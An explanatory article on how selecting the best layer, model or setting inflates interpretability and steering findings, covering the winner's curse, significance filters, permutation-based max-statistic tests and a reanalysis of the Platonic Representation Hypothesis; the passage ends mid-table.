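# Selection bias in alignment findings drawn from the models and layers that worked

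## How interpretability and steering findings are selected

Interpretability researchers study how a trained AI model produces its outputs by examining the numbers it computes along the way. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, want to use this work to detect properties such as deception from a model's internal state, and to change the model's behaviour by altering that state. Researchers often try many places to look and many ways to intervene, and the figure they publish is often the best one. Selection bias is the resulting gap between the published finding and the truth. The effect tends to look larger than it is, and it seems to hold for more models than it does.

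Suppose a team has ten language models and wants to make them less sycophantic, meaning less ready to agree with a user who is wrong. Each model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of processing stages called layers. Assume each model has 32 layers, a common number among the smaller models in this literature. Each layer computes a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, for every token.

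The team follows a recipe from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It takes a multiple-choice question with two options, one of them sycophantic, and feeds it to the model twice, once ending in each answer letter. It records the activations at the letter both times and subtracts one set from the other. Then it averages the differences over several hundred questions:

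$$v_L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_L(q_i, s_i) - a_L(q_i, t_i)\right]$$

Here $a_L(q_i, s_i)$ stands for the activations at layer $L$ when question $q_i$ ends in the sycophantic letter, and $a_L(q_i, t_i)$ for those when it ends in the other letter. Subtracting one from the other cancels whatever the two versions share. The average difference, $v_L$, is a steering vector. While the model writes a reply, the team adds $\alpha v_L$ to the activations at layer $L$. The multiplier $\alpha$ is the strength, and a negative strength pushes the model away from sycophancy.

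A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from the same activations, for instance by scoring how likely a text is to be deceptive. A team building a probe also has to choose a layer, so most of what follows applies to probes too.

The recipe doesn't specify which layer to steer or how strongly, so the team tries all 32 layers at five strengths in each of the ten models, for a total of 1,600 combinations. For each combination, it asks the steered model the same 50 test questions and records how much the share of sycophantic answers falls. The largest drop, 24 percentage points, comes from the seventh model at layer 14 and strength −2. The team publishes that result under a title about reducing sycophancy in language models and gives the other nine models at most a line in an appendix.

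The 24 points are a real measurement, and nobody cheated. But they are also the highest score from a search, and the team reported that score on the same data it used for the search.

### Choices that can depend on the result

Layer choice is the obvious source of selection bias, and the best-known real case is close to the imagined one. Panickssery and colleagues held out 50 questions when building each steering vector. They then scored every layer on those 50, found the peak around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat (an open model from Meta), and reported the effect at layer 13. The questions were held out from building the vector but not from choosing the layer, so they are a weaker test than questions held out from both. The bias is probably slight here, because the neighbouring layers also did well and the seven behaviours they tested peaked at similar depths.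 In the 13-billion-parameter version, the best layer was usually 14 or 15, but their comparison of steering with written instructions used layer 13, so those figures are mostly not maxima.

A sweep over layers always yields a best layer, even in a model where the method barely works. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tests a vector that steers towards the use of analogies, and gives the layer that scored best on 100 development prompts in each of 14 models. Three models, all versions of Google's Gemma 2 without instruction training, scored far below the rest, and their best layers were 2, 5 and 0. The instruction-trained versions of the same three models scored two to three times as high and peaked at layers 9, 18 and 16. The early peaks may be real, but when every layer scores poorly, small chance differences can easily determine which one scores best.

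Token position is a less visible choice. A probe can read the activations at the last token only, or average over all of them. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tried both on one 32-layer model, scoring each probe by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). For spotting high-stakes conversations in unfamiliar data, the best averaging probe reached 0.774 and the two last-token probes about 0.69. For sycophancy, a last-token probe did best, at 0.879. They sensibly attribute this to their sycophantic and candid replies differing mainly in the final word. A team could try both positions, report only one, and appear to have made a sensible choice whichever it reported.

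Bajwa and Poesio also found that a behaviour can be easiest to detect at a layer much later than those where steering works. For high-stakes awareness, detection peaked at layer 20, while steering was strongest at layers 6 to 10. A team that wants to both detect and steer a behaviour therefore needs to search for the best layers separately for each task.

Researchers can't avoid some tuning of steering strength, because a model steered too hard stops making sense. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) stops its sweep at strengths of ±10 because the text turns to gibberish beyond that range. Panickssery and colleagues also narrowed their range after exploring a wider one. These decisions are reasonable, but they still depend on results.

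The choice of prompt gives researchers more room to select. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, and none was clearly best. But the vectors often pointed in different directions, and they often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual examples. If no type is clearly best, a team that reports the highest-scoring of the seven is choosing largely on noise.

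The choice of metric can also change the finding. Bajwa and Poesio measured steering in two ways. They had the steered model read a transcript and answer whether the behaviour was present, and they had a second language model rate the steered model's own replies from 1 to 10. At one setting for sycophancy, the first measure moved in the wrong direction (−0.53, where +1 would be full success), while the second rose from about 1 to 9.71. The replies at that setting had also become fairly incoherent. A paper could report that the same vector at the same strength backfires or that it works almost perfectly, depending on the measure used. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports a milder discrepancy. The sign of a vector determined whether it raised or lowered hallucination on multiple-choice questions, but both signs raised it slightly in free writing.

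A team can also select by model, trying ten and featuring one. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that this leaves no trace in the finished paper, and that a team can test six models, report the three that worked, and present them as evidence of robustness. Vaccaro studies models' behaviour rather than their internals, but the choices are mostly the same. To show their combined effect, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let a first number pull later estimates towards it. Nine models, three system prompts, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of one experiment. Some versions showed reversed anchoring, some showed none, and some showed effects well above the human range. Adding two token positions, three prompts and two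 metrics to the imagined team's search would likewise increase its 1,600 combinations to 19,200.

The decision whether to publish comes last. It can produce a selected maximum even when no team searches. Suppose ten teams each test one model at one layer, fixed in advance, and only the team with the striking result writes it up. Readers of the literature then see the same thing as readers of the imagined paper, even though no team did anything a reviewer could object to.

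### Choices made for convenience

Researchers often choose models for reasons unrelated to how the results turn out. Steering requires access to activations, which rules out models that companies offer only through an interface, so *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) used only open models. Small models are practical because they fit on one graphics card, and old models are useful because there is earlier research to compare with. In *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on what language models know about grammar, Google's 2018 model BERT accounts for 30% of the results and four models account for 62%. The review attributes the focus on BERT to its early availability, strong baseline performance and suitability for many questions.

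Layers can also be fixed in advance. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose a layer about 44% of the way through each of three models before comparing depths. They then swept ten depths to check the choice. Averaged over their concepts, probes at the chosen layer scored within 0.004 of those at the best layer in every model.

The same decision can fall on either side of the line, depending on when and why researchers make it.

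| Choice | Made for convenience or in advance | Made because of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its weights are open and it fits the hardware | It showed the largest effect of ten |
| Layer | A fixed depth, named before any test | The peak of a sweep |
| Token position | The one an earlier method used | The one that gave the best score |
| Strength | One standard unit | The value with the largest change before the text broke down |
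| Prompt | The template that came with the dataset | The wording under which the vector worked |
| Metric | The benchmark's usual score | Whichever score moved more |
| Publication | A write-up promised whatever happens | A write-up because it worked |

Choosing a model or layer for convenience does not favour lucky measurements, because researchers make the choice before seeing any results. The findings may still not hold for other models. Small open models may differ from large closed ones in ways that affect steering, and even many careful studies of BERT do not establish how other models behave. In a mixed case, a team uses layer 13 because it did best in an earlier sweep. The earlier team's luck carries over if the new team reuses the same test questions, but not if it measures the effect on new data.

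### Three kinds of claim

How selection affects a finding depends on what the researchers claim. The weakest claim is that the effect exists in at least one language model, for example that a steering vector can reduce some model's sycophancy. A stronger claim is that the method works in a particular model at a particular setting, usually with an effect size, such as 24 points in the seventh model at layer 14 and strength −2. The strongest claim is that the method works in language models in general.

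Researchers easily move between these kinds of claim, often within one abstract. Panickssery and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 2 and named the model in their title, which is the second kind of claim. They end their abstract by saying that the method sheds light on how large language models represent high-level concepts, which is closer to the third. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most studies tracing a computation inside a network use a single model, often one saved copy from one training run. A circuit found in GPT-2 small may not exist in GPT-2 medium, or in a second GPT-2 small trained from a different random start.

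A claim about language models in general is a claim about a population, but as Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, nobody has defined a representative sample of that population. Sadeghi and Becker at least stated their standard. They counted their main hypothesis as universal only if it held in all three of their models, which is a strict rule applied to a very small sample.

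"Works in general" is also ambiguous. It could mean that one setting, such as layer 14, works in every model, or that repeating the whole procedure, with a fresh sweep in each new model, finds some layer that works. Raj's results are evidence against the first reading, because the best layers across seven behaviours were 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2 and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. The second reading is more plausible, but it means that anyone who wants to use or test the method has to search again in every model.

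### Two errors

Go back to the 24 points, and suppose the team could find out the truth. It puts a thousand new questions to the seventh model at the same layer and strength, and the fall is 17 points. Then it takes twenty models that played no part in the search, chooses a layer and strength in each, measures the effect on fresh questions, and gets an average of 6. The published figure now splits into three parts:

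$$y = \mu + u + e, \qquad 24 = 6 + 11 + 7$$

Here $\mu$ is the average true effect across models, $u$ is how much the true effect in this model exceeds that average, and $e$ is measurement error, which in this case arose because the 50 test questions happened to suit this vector. By picking the largest $y$ in its sweep, the team favoured combinations with a large $u$ and those with a large $e$, and it could not tell from the sweep alone how large each was.

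The 7 points come from luck in the winning measurement, so they overstate the effect on the seventh model itself. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, the tendency of a result chosen for being large to overstate the true effect. The 11 points are real. The seventh model responds unusually well to steering, and anyone who uses it will get the benefit. These points become an error only when someone takes that model as typical. How large this error can get depends on the between-model spread, $\tau$, which measures how much the true effect differs from one model to another.

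Searching for the best layers and strengths need not inflate results much. When Raj chose them on one set of questions and measured the effects again on another, the average gain went from 0.125 to 0.124. The error from testing only a few models sometimes looks large. Da Silva and colleagues tried three steering methods on up to 36 models, after the methods' inventors had tested them on a handful, and found many models in which the methods brought no improvement.

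More data from the same model reduces $e$ but does not change $u$. The imagined team could publish its corrected estimate of 17 points with a very narrow margin of error and still be wrong by 11 points about the average model. Conversely, if another group tries the vector recipe on an eleventh model and sees no effect, that alone does not show that the original result was a fluke, because the seventh model may be the kind in which steering works.

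## Why the best of many measurements overstates the true effect

Of the 24 points that the imagined team published, 7 came from luck in the winning measurement. This part of the error can occur in any field when someone measures several things imperfectly and takes the highest score at face value. Although each score is as likely to be too high as too low, the highest is usually too high because luck helps a candidate come first.

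### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

According to the trade magazine AAPG Explorer, the term "winner's curse" first appeared in a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, on why oil companies had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Several companies submit sealed bids for a tract, and the oil in it is worth about the same to all of them, but each company relies on its own experts' estimate. Even if those estimates are right on average, the company with the most optimistic one tends to win, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued. *On Competitive Bidding* later supported the argument with a mathematical model and showed that it holds much more generally.

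Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, describes a classroom version in which Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' average guess was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the winners overpaid on average even though the group underestimated the value. The evidence from the Gulf leases is mixed. One analysis of 1,223 leases found an average loss of $192,128 each, while another, with different assumptions about prices and interest, found that the companies made money. Even in the second analysis, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by scaling all their bids down.

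Thaler points out that a winning bidder can be cursed by paying more than the tract is worth or by making a smaller profit than it expected. Only the shortfall from expectations applies to research, since nobody buys the winning layer. Brown had described in 1974 how, when a firm picks a few investment projects out of many, their revenues tend to fall short of the projections, even when the projections for the whole set are right on average. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Economists now treat it as a general problem. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, apply it to the best policy in a randomised trial and the best investment strategy in past data, and warn that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable too.

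Choosing the option with the best estimate is usually still the right decision, but *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains that it is a mistake to reuse that estimate as a forecast. Averaging over many choices doesn't remove the error. If an analyst takes the better-looking option in each branch of a decision tree and averages the estimated payoffs, the average tends to be too high because each chosen estimate tends to be too high. A paper that averages the best layer's score from each of ten models has the same problem.

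### How large the error is

The winner's curse is the average gap between the winner's measured effect and that same winner's true effect:

$$\text{winner's curse} = E\left[\hat\theta_{\text{win}} - \theta_{\text{win}}\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is a true effect, $\hat\theta$ is its measured value, and $E$ stands for the average over many repetitions of the whole search. The simplest case has $K$ candidates with the same true effect $\theta$. Each measurement adds an independent error from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The expected best score is then

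$$E\left[\max_i \hat\theta_i\right] = \theta + s\,\kappa(K)$$

where $\kappa(K)$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It has no simple exact formula, but a computer can calculate it to many decimal places, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the values up to $K = 200$.

| Candidates, $K$ | 2 | 4 | 10 | 32 | 100 | 200 |
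|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa(K)$ | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 2.07 | 2.51 | 2.75 |

People often use $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ instead, but that is an upper bound and a poor approximation for small searches. For 32 candidates it gives 2.63. $\kappa$ itself grows slowly with $K$, so most of the bias comes from the first few candidates. Even the imagined team's 1,600 combinations would bring $\kappa$ only to about 3.4, if they were all equally good and had independent errors.

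Now take a sweep over 32 layers in which steering truly succeeds 60% of the time at every layer. The team tests each layer on 50 prompts. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one score, is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.069$$

or 6.9 percentage points. The expected best score is therefore 60 + 2.07 × 6.9, or about 74%. No layer is better than any other, so the extra 14 points are all luck. A layer named in advance would score 74% or more only about 3% of the time, but at least one of 32 will do so about 60% of the time.

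With 500 prompts per layer, the standard error falls to 2.2 points and the expected best score falls to about 64.5%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

### Layers tested on the same prompts

So far the errors have been independent, and in a real sweep they aren't. The team normally tests every layer on the same 50 prompts, and if those prompts happen to be easy, all the scores rise together. Suppose the errors of any two layers have the same correlation $\rho$. Each layer's error then splits into a part that all layers share and a part of its own:

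$$\varepsilon_i = s\sqrt{\rho}\,z_0 + s\sqrt{1-\rho}\,z_i$$

where $z_0$ and all the $z_i$ are independent standard normal draws. The shared part is the same for every layer, so it can't affect which layer wins, and it comes out of the maximum:

$$\max_i \varepsilon_i = s\sqrt{\rho}\,z_0 + s\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\max_i z_i$$

*Sharp threshold for alignment of graph databases with Gaussian weights* (2020) uses the same rewriting in a proof about matching databases. Since $z_0$ averages zero, the expected excess is $s\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\kappa(K)$. With $\rho = 0.9$, the excess in the 32-layer sweep drops from 14.3 points to 4.5, and the expected best score is about 64.5%. This matches the result with 500 prompts exactly, because both changes divide the excess by $\sqrt{10}$.

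They aren't equally helpful, though, because with 50 shared prompts the common part of the error still has a standard deviation of 6.6 points. This error moves the whole sweep up or down, so the best layer in a single study could easily come out at 58% or 71%. Ten times as many prompts would shrink that error as well.

When the measurements are precise and the candidates few, the curse can be negligible. Sadeghi and Becker at first chose the best probe direction at each depth on the same data they used to report its score. When they instead chose the direction on one set of held-out examples and reported its score on another, the results barely changed. For every model and concept, the score at the depth they had fixed in advance was within 0.006 of the score at the best depth, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One of their typical confidence intervals, 0.952 to 0.968, implies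 a standard error of about 0.004. With that standard error, the formula gives an excess of only about 0.006 for ten equally good depths with independent errors, and shared errors would make it smaller.

### When some candidates really are better

Layers are rarely all equally good, and real differences between them reduce the overstatement. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If the options are equal, so that it doesn't matter which one wins, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. If each is one standard error better than the next, the excess is 0.54, and at a spacing of three standard errors it is 0.07. Their original paper gave 0.22 for a spacing of one, so the overstatement shrinks more slowly than they first reported. Over the same range, the chance of picking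 the truly best option rises from 33% to 98%.

The size of the overstatement also depends on whether the better candidate won. Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, derive the bias for a choice between two treatments, given which one comes out ahead. Applied to two layers whose true success rates differ by 10 points, with a standard error of 6.9 on each, their formula gives an excess of about 1.4 points when the better layer wins. The worse layer wins about 15% of the time, and its score is then about 7.5 points too high, because it can win only when noise overcomes the 10-point gap.

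For larger searches, Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, split the winner's lead into real gain and luck. Let the candidates' true effects follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $d$, and let $s$ now stand for each candidate's own error, leaving out whatever they all share. On average, the winner's measured lead over the mean candidate is

$$\kappa(K)\sqrt{d^2 + s^2}, \qquad \text{of which a share } h = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + s^2} \text{ is real.}$$

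If the candidates don't differ at all, $h$ is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If the 32 layers' true success rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, the same as the measurement error, half of the best layer's lead is real. The best layer scores about 80% on average, but its true rate is about 70%, so the team reports a gain of about 20 points from a search that gained about 10.

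### Results that must pass a threshold

A single candidate can be overstated too, if people hear about it only when it does well. Hu and Tang work out a stark case. A change makes performance worse by exactly one standard error, so its true effect is $-s$, and the team keeps it only if its measured effect is positive. That requires an upward error larger than $s$, which happens about 16% of the time. The average error in those cases is

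$$s\,\frac{\phi(1)}{1-\Phi(1)} \approx 1.53\,s$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area to its left. If the team kept every result, the errors would average zero. In the results that pass, a change that does harm of size $s$ looks on average like an improvement of about $0.53s$. With a standard error of 7 points, a steering vector that makes a model 7 points more sycophantic would seem to make it almost 4 points less so.

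Statistical significance is the most common threshold of this kind, and how much it inflates results depends on power, the chance that a study of a real effect reaches significance. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the relative overstatement always falls as power rises, and that the usual confidence interval of a significant result misses the true effect too often when power is below 50%. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts the average exaggeration at 2.9 times when power is 13%. At 6% power, significant results exaggerate the effect 9.7 times on average and 24% of them have the wrong sign, according to a calculation by Gelman and Carlin cited in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026).

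Steering experiments can easily have low power. Suppose a vector truly changes a behaviour by 7 points and the standard error is also 7, which is roughly what 50 prompts give. The power is about 17%, and results that reach significance will show an average change of about 17 points.

The inflated figure can then lead researchers to make the follow-up study too small. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* describes a drug that seems to cut the risk of a bad outcome by 35% when the true reduction is 8%. Researchers use the larger figure to plan the next trial and conclude that 500 patients will be enough. That is far too few to detect a reduction of 8%, so the trial shows no effect, and people say that the first result failed to replicate. A team replicating a steering result can make the same mistake if it uses the published effect to decide how many prompts to test.

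### A test in self-improvement loops

All these formulas assume normal errors, so they are worth checking where good estimates of the true effects exist. Hu and Tang did so with language models that rewrite their own instructions. They searched over instructions rather than layers, but the selection step was the same. In each round, a Qwen model (an open model) received its current instruction and four questions it had got wrong, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. Hu and Tang scored these on a selection set of 16 to 256 items and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types, sorting bank customers' messages by intent, and solving school mathematics problems. In some runs, they also scored every candidate on 600 held-out items.

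Most rewrites after the first were harmful. Depending on the setting, only 4 to 39% truly improved on the instruction they would replace. The errors of rival candidates had a correlation of roughly 0.40 to 0.56, which reduces the winner's curse by between a fifth and a third. Layers of one model may well share more of their error, but this study can't show whether they do.

Hu and Tang tested how much of a winner's lead is real and how much is luck. They divided the 600 held-out items into two parts, picked the best candidate of each round on one part, and measured it again on the other, repeating this 200 times. The share of the winner's lead that survived was close to the predicted share, differing by an average of 0.064 under the normal model and 0.034 when they used the actual spread of effects. When they used 16 items to pick the winner, between 1% and 51% of its lead was real.

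They then looked at ordinary loops, which choose candidates using only a small set. In these loops, a candidate must rank first and also pass a threshold, and both requirements add to the overstatement. The table gives the average overstatement, in percentage points, for changes accepted in the first round.

| Items in the selection set | Observed | Predicted | Predicted if the threshold played no role |
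|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The predictions match the observed figures only on average. With 16 items, the prediction for the bank messages was 7.0 points and the observed figure was 12.9, while for the smaller model on question sorting the prediction was 5.9 and the observed figure was 1.9. Each of these comparisons is based on a handful of accepted changes.

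After the first round, the formulas no longer strictly apply because the loop keeps reusing the same items. With 16 items, luck inflated the current instruction's score by 7.6 points in the first three rounds and by 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. Each later change added less luck than the formula would give for fresh items, 5.2 points rather than 9.7. A plausible reason is that a new candidate has to beat an instruction whose score is already inflated by luck. A steering team is in a similar position if it picks its layer, then its strength and then its prompt on the same 50 questions.

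The strongest evidence comes from a second set of runs, for which Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in advance. They used four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each condition. At the end of the runs, the loop's own score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. This drop in the gap was statistically significant in three of the four combinations and fell just short of significance in the fourth, which used the bank messages. In that setting, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points with 16 items, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

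Their other predictions did less well. A larger selection set led to better instructions for sorting questions (for the smaller model, a true gain of 24.2 points instead of 13.7) but not for mathematics. Stricter rules for accepting a change didn't improve the final result. One rule chose the winner on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half. Loops using this rule ended 1.6 points below those that kept whatever scored better, a difference within the noise. A possible reason is that a rule that rejects lucky candidates also rejects some good ones.

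Hu and Tang found the same inflation in GEPA, a published tool that automatically searches for better instructions. With 16 validation items, GEPA's internal score rose by 38.8 points on question sorting, while the true gain was 19.2 points. On the bank messages, the score rose by 18.8 points, while the true gain was 1.2. GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets, so their published results don't have this problem.

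Hu and Tang removed the average bias in the reported gain with a small audit, scoring the first and the latest instruction on 64 items that had played no part in the selection. When 16 items were used for selection, the audit reduced the typical error of a single estimate from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as the average true gain in those runs, so an unbiased estimate from 64 items can be too imprecise to be of much use.

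### Related errors

The winner's curse is different from regression to the mean. If the team retests all 32 layers on new prompts, the top layer's score will tend to fall from 74% towards 60%, and the bottom layer's score will tend to rise from about 46%. This regression to the mean happens whatever the team publishes. The winner's curse is the error of treating the 74% as the layer's true success rate. A team that retests the winner and reports the second score will see regression to the mean without making that error.

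Overfitting usually means that a flexible model has learned chance patterns in its training data. A probe with thousands of weights can do this at a single layer, without any search. The winner's curse can inflate the best score among 32 fixed steering vectors, even if nobody adjusted them to the test prompts. The two problems are harder to tell apart when a team tunes many settings on its test data, which people often call overfitting to the test set.

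Publication bias comes from the same selection by threshold, applied across a whole literature. A team can avoid it by publishing all 32 scores. The highest score still overestimates that layer's true score, however, and anyone who quotes only that number reintroduces the bias.

A false positive is a claim that an effect exists when it doesn't, but the winner's curse also distorts real effects. Suppose the unsteered model succeeds on 50% of prompts, every layer in the example truly adds 10 points, and the team reports a gain of 24. The team is right that steering works, but it overstates the gain by 14 points. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) includes a case in which a real effect appears to be 550% of its true size. Statisticians call this a type M error, an error of magnitude. Hypothesis testing doesn't count it as an error, because the team neither claimed an absent effect nor missed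 a real one. The two problems can also occur together. If steering did nothing and all 32 layers stayed at 50%, the best of them would still score about 65% on 50 prompts.

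## Testing the best layer against what chance would produce

A team that reports its best layer has to show that the result is more than luck. The usual evidence is a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if there were no real effect. This works for a layer the team named in advance, but not for the best layer from a sweep, because the best of many chance scores is usually high.

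If steering does nothing and each of 32 layers has a 50% chance of success on each of 50 prompts, the best layer still scores about 65% on average. A layer that scores 66% would have a p-value of about 0.016 if tested alone, so the best layer in a typical sweep looks significant even when steering has no effect. If each layer has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the layers err independently, the chance of at least one false alarm among 32 is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or about 81%.

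The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide 0.05 by the number of layers $K$. With 32 layers, the winner then needs a p-value below 0.0016. This is valid because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities:

$$P\left(\text{some layer has } p \le \tfrac{0.05}{K}\right) \le K \times \frac{0.05}{K} = 0.05$$

The inequality holds however the layers are related, but the correction is stricter than necessary when they behave alike. If all 32 layers always gave the same score, the team would be running only one test, and the correction would needlessly hold it to a threshold of 0.0016. Real layers fall between identical and independent. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that correlation between neighbouring layers reduces the effective number of comparisons.

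The Bonferroni correction can substantially reduce a test's power when layers' errors are correlated. Suppose the errors of any two layers have a correlation of 0.9. A layer named in advance needs 32 successes out of 50 to reach significance, and the best of 32 layers should need about 34. The Bonferroni correction raises the requirement to 36, which brings the false alarm rate below 1% when the team was willing to accept 5%. For a search over 1,089 locations, like one in the open model Mistral-7B, the correction lowers the significance cutoff for each location to about 0.00005.

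### The max-statistic test

A team can avoid guessing the effective number of comparisons by measuring how high the best score gets when there is nothing to find. Suppose it has trained a probe at every layer to tell deceptive texts from honest ones. The test has five steps:

1. Run the search on the real data and keep the best score, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the labels "deceptive" and "honest" among the texts.
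3. Rerun the whole search with the shuffled labels, using the same shuffle at every layer, and keep the best score, whichever layer it comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles, $B$ times in all, to get $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$.
5. Compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $\#$ stands for the number of shuffles that meet the condition. If 24 of 999 shuffled searches do at least as well as the real one, $p$ is 25/1000, or 0.025.

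The shuffled maxima form the null distribution, the spread of scores that the search yields when there is no real effect. The 1 in the numerator and the denominator stands for the real labelling. If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, the real labelling is one more random arrangement, and its best score is equally likely to take any rank among the $B + 1$. So the chance of $p \le 0.05$ is at most 5%, however few shuffles the team runs. Fewer shuffles do make the test coarser, and with 19 the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

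The shuffle has to be the same at every layer to preserve the correlation between real layers, whose errors rise and fall together because they process the same texts. With a fresh shuffle at each layer, the scores would vary more independently, so their maximum would tend to be higher and the test would again be too strict, much like the Bonferroni correction.

Step 3 has to include every choice that depended on the results. If the team also tried two token positions and three prompts and kept the best combination, each shuffled search has to try the same combinations and keep the best one. Shuffling only at the winning layer gives the ordinary p-value, which isn't corrected for the search.

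The shuffle also has to account for the structure of the data. If the 500 texts come from 50 scenarios with ten versions each, they aren't 500 independent examples. In such cases, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricting the shuffle, for example by shuffling within groups or shuffling whole groups together.

The test takes little compute for probes, since the team can store the activations once and only refit the classifiers. Steering takes much more, because the imagined team's 1,600 combinations with 50 prompts each require 80,000 replies, and 200 shuffled searches would require 16 million. The team could instead run the test on a smaller search, or choose a setting on one dataset and test only that setting on another.

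A low p-value is evidence that some layer carries information about the label, but it does not correct the best layer's score. If that layer scores 74% with $p = 0.001$, part of the 74% is still due to luck.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Westfall and Young described the max-statistic test in 1993, and brain-imaging researchers have used it for decades. Gröger and colleagues applied it to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a prominent claim about AI models that Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. The hypothesis holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared picture of reality, even if one model processes images and another text.

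To measure alignment, researchers give pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then compute how similarly the two models arrange the items. Nobody knows in advance which layers should match, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest similarity. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs. Larger models usually have more layers, so comparing them gives more chances of a high score.

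Gröger and colleagues derived a bound on how much this can matter. Let $M$ be the number of layer pairs, $\mu$ the average similarity of unrelated layers, and $\sigma$ a measure of how far chance scores spread above it. If the scores' upper tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, then

$$P(T_{\max} - \mu \ge t) \le M e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$$

This is the Bonferroni argument again, a sum of $M$ small probabilities. The right-hand side exceeds 1, and so is uninformative, until $t$ reaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$. Beyond that point it falls quickly. Adding up the probabilities over all $t$ gives

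$$E[T_{\max}] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for a constant $C$, which can be 3. The bound doesn't require the layer pairs to be independent. It grows slowly, though. Going from two models with 2 layers each to two with 128 layers each raises $M$ from 4 to 16,384 but $\sqrt{\log M}$ only by a factor of about 2.6.

They also simulated the inflation, because an upper bound can't prove that it occurs. They filled the layers of two imaginary models with unrelated random numbers and took the highest similarity over all layer pairs. This maximum was higher with 128 layers than with 2, although the models were unrelated in both cases. Correcting each layer pair separately before taking the maximum didn't remove the inflation, but comparing the maximum with maxima computed from shuffled data did.

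#### A separate error from width

A second error affects the same comparisons. It does not come from searching, and is just as large when a team compares a single pair of layers chosen in advance. Linear CKA, a popular similarity measure, compares the pattern of similarities among all items in one model with the pattern in the other. When a layer's width $d$ (how many numbers it computes for each item) is large relative to the number of items $n$, two unrelated layers score well above zero. In simulations with random data, the chance score approached 0.8 out of a maximum of 1.

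A measure of neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem. For each item, it takes the $k$ nearest other items in each model and computes the fraction that the two lists share. With $n$ items, the fraction expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width of the layers. For 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, that is about 1%.

The two errors add up, because width raises the chance score of every layer pair and taking the highest of those scores raises the result further. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so both errors inflate their raw scores more than those of smaller models.

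#### What survived

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison on 1,024 pictures with captions, using three families of language models and five of vision models, 204 model pairs in all. They shuffled which caption went with which picture, kept the shuffle the same across layers, and took the maximum each time. This corrects for depth and width together. They then rescaled each score so that 0 meant no better than the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima and 1 meant perfect similarity:

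$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}} - c}{1 - c},\ 0\right)$$

where $c$ is that 95th percentile. Convergence means that similarity should rise with capability, so they correlated the scores with a ranking of the language models by performance.

| Similarity measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
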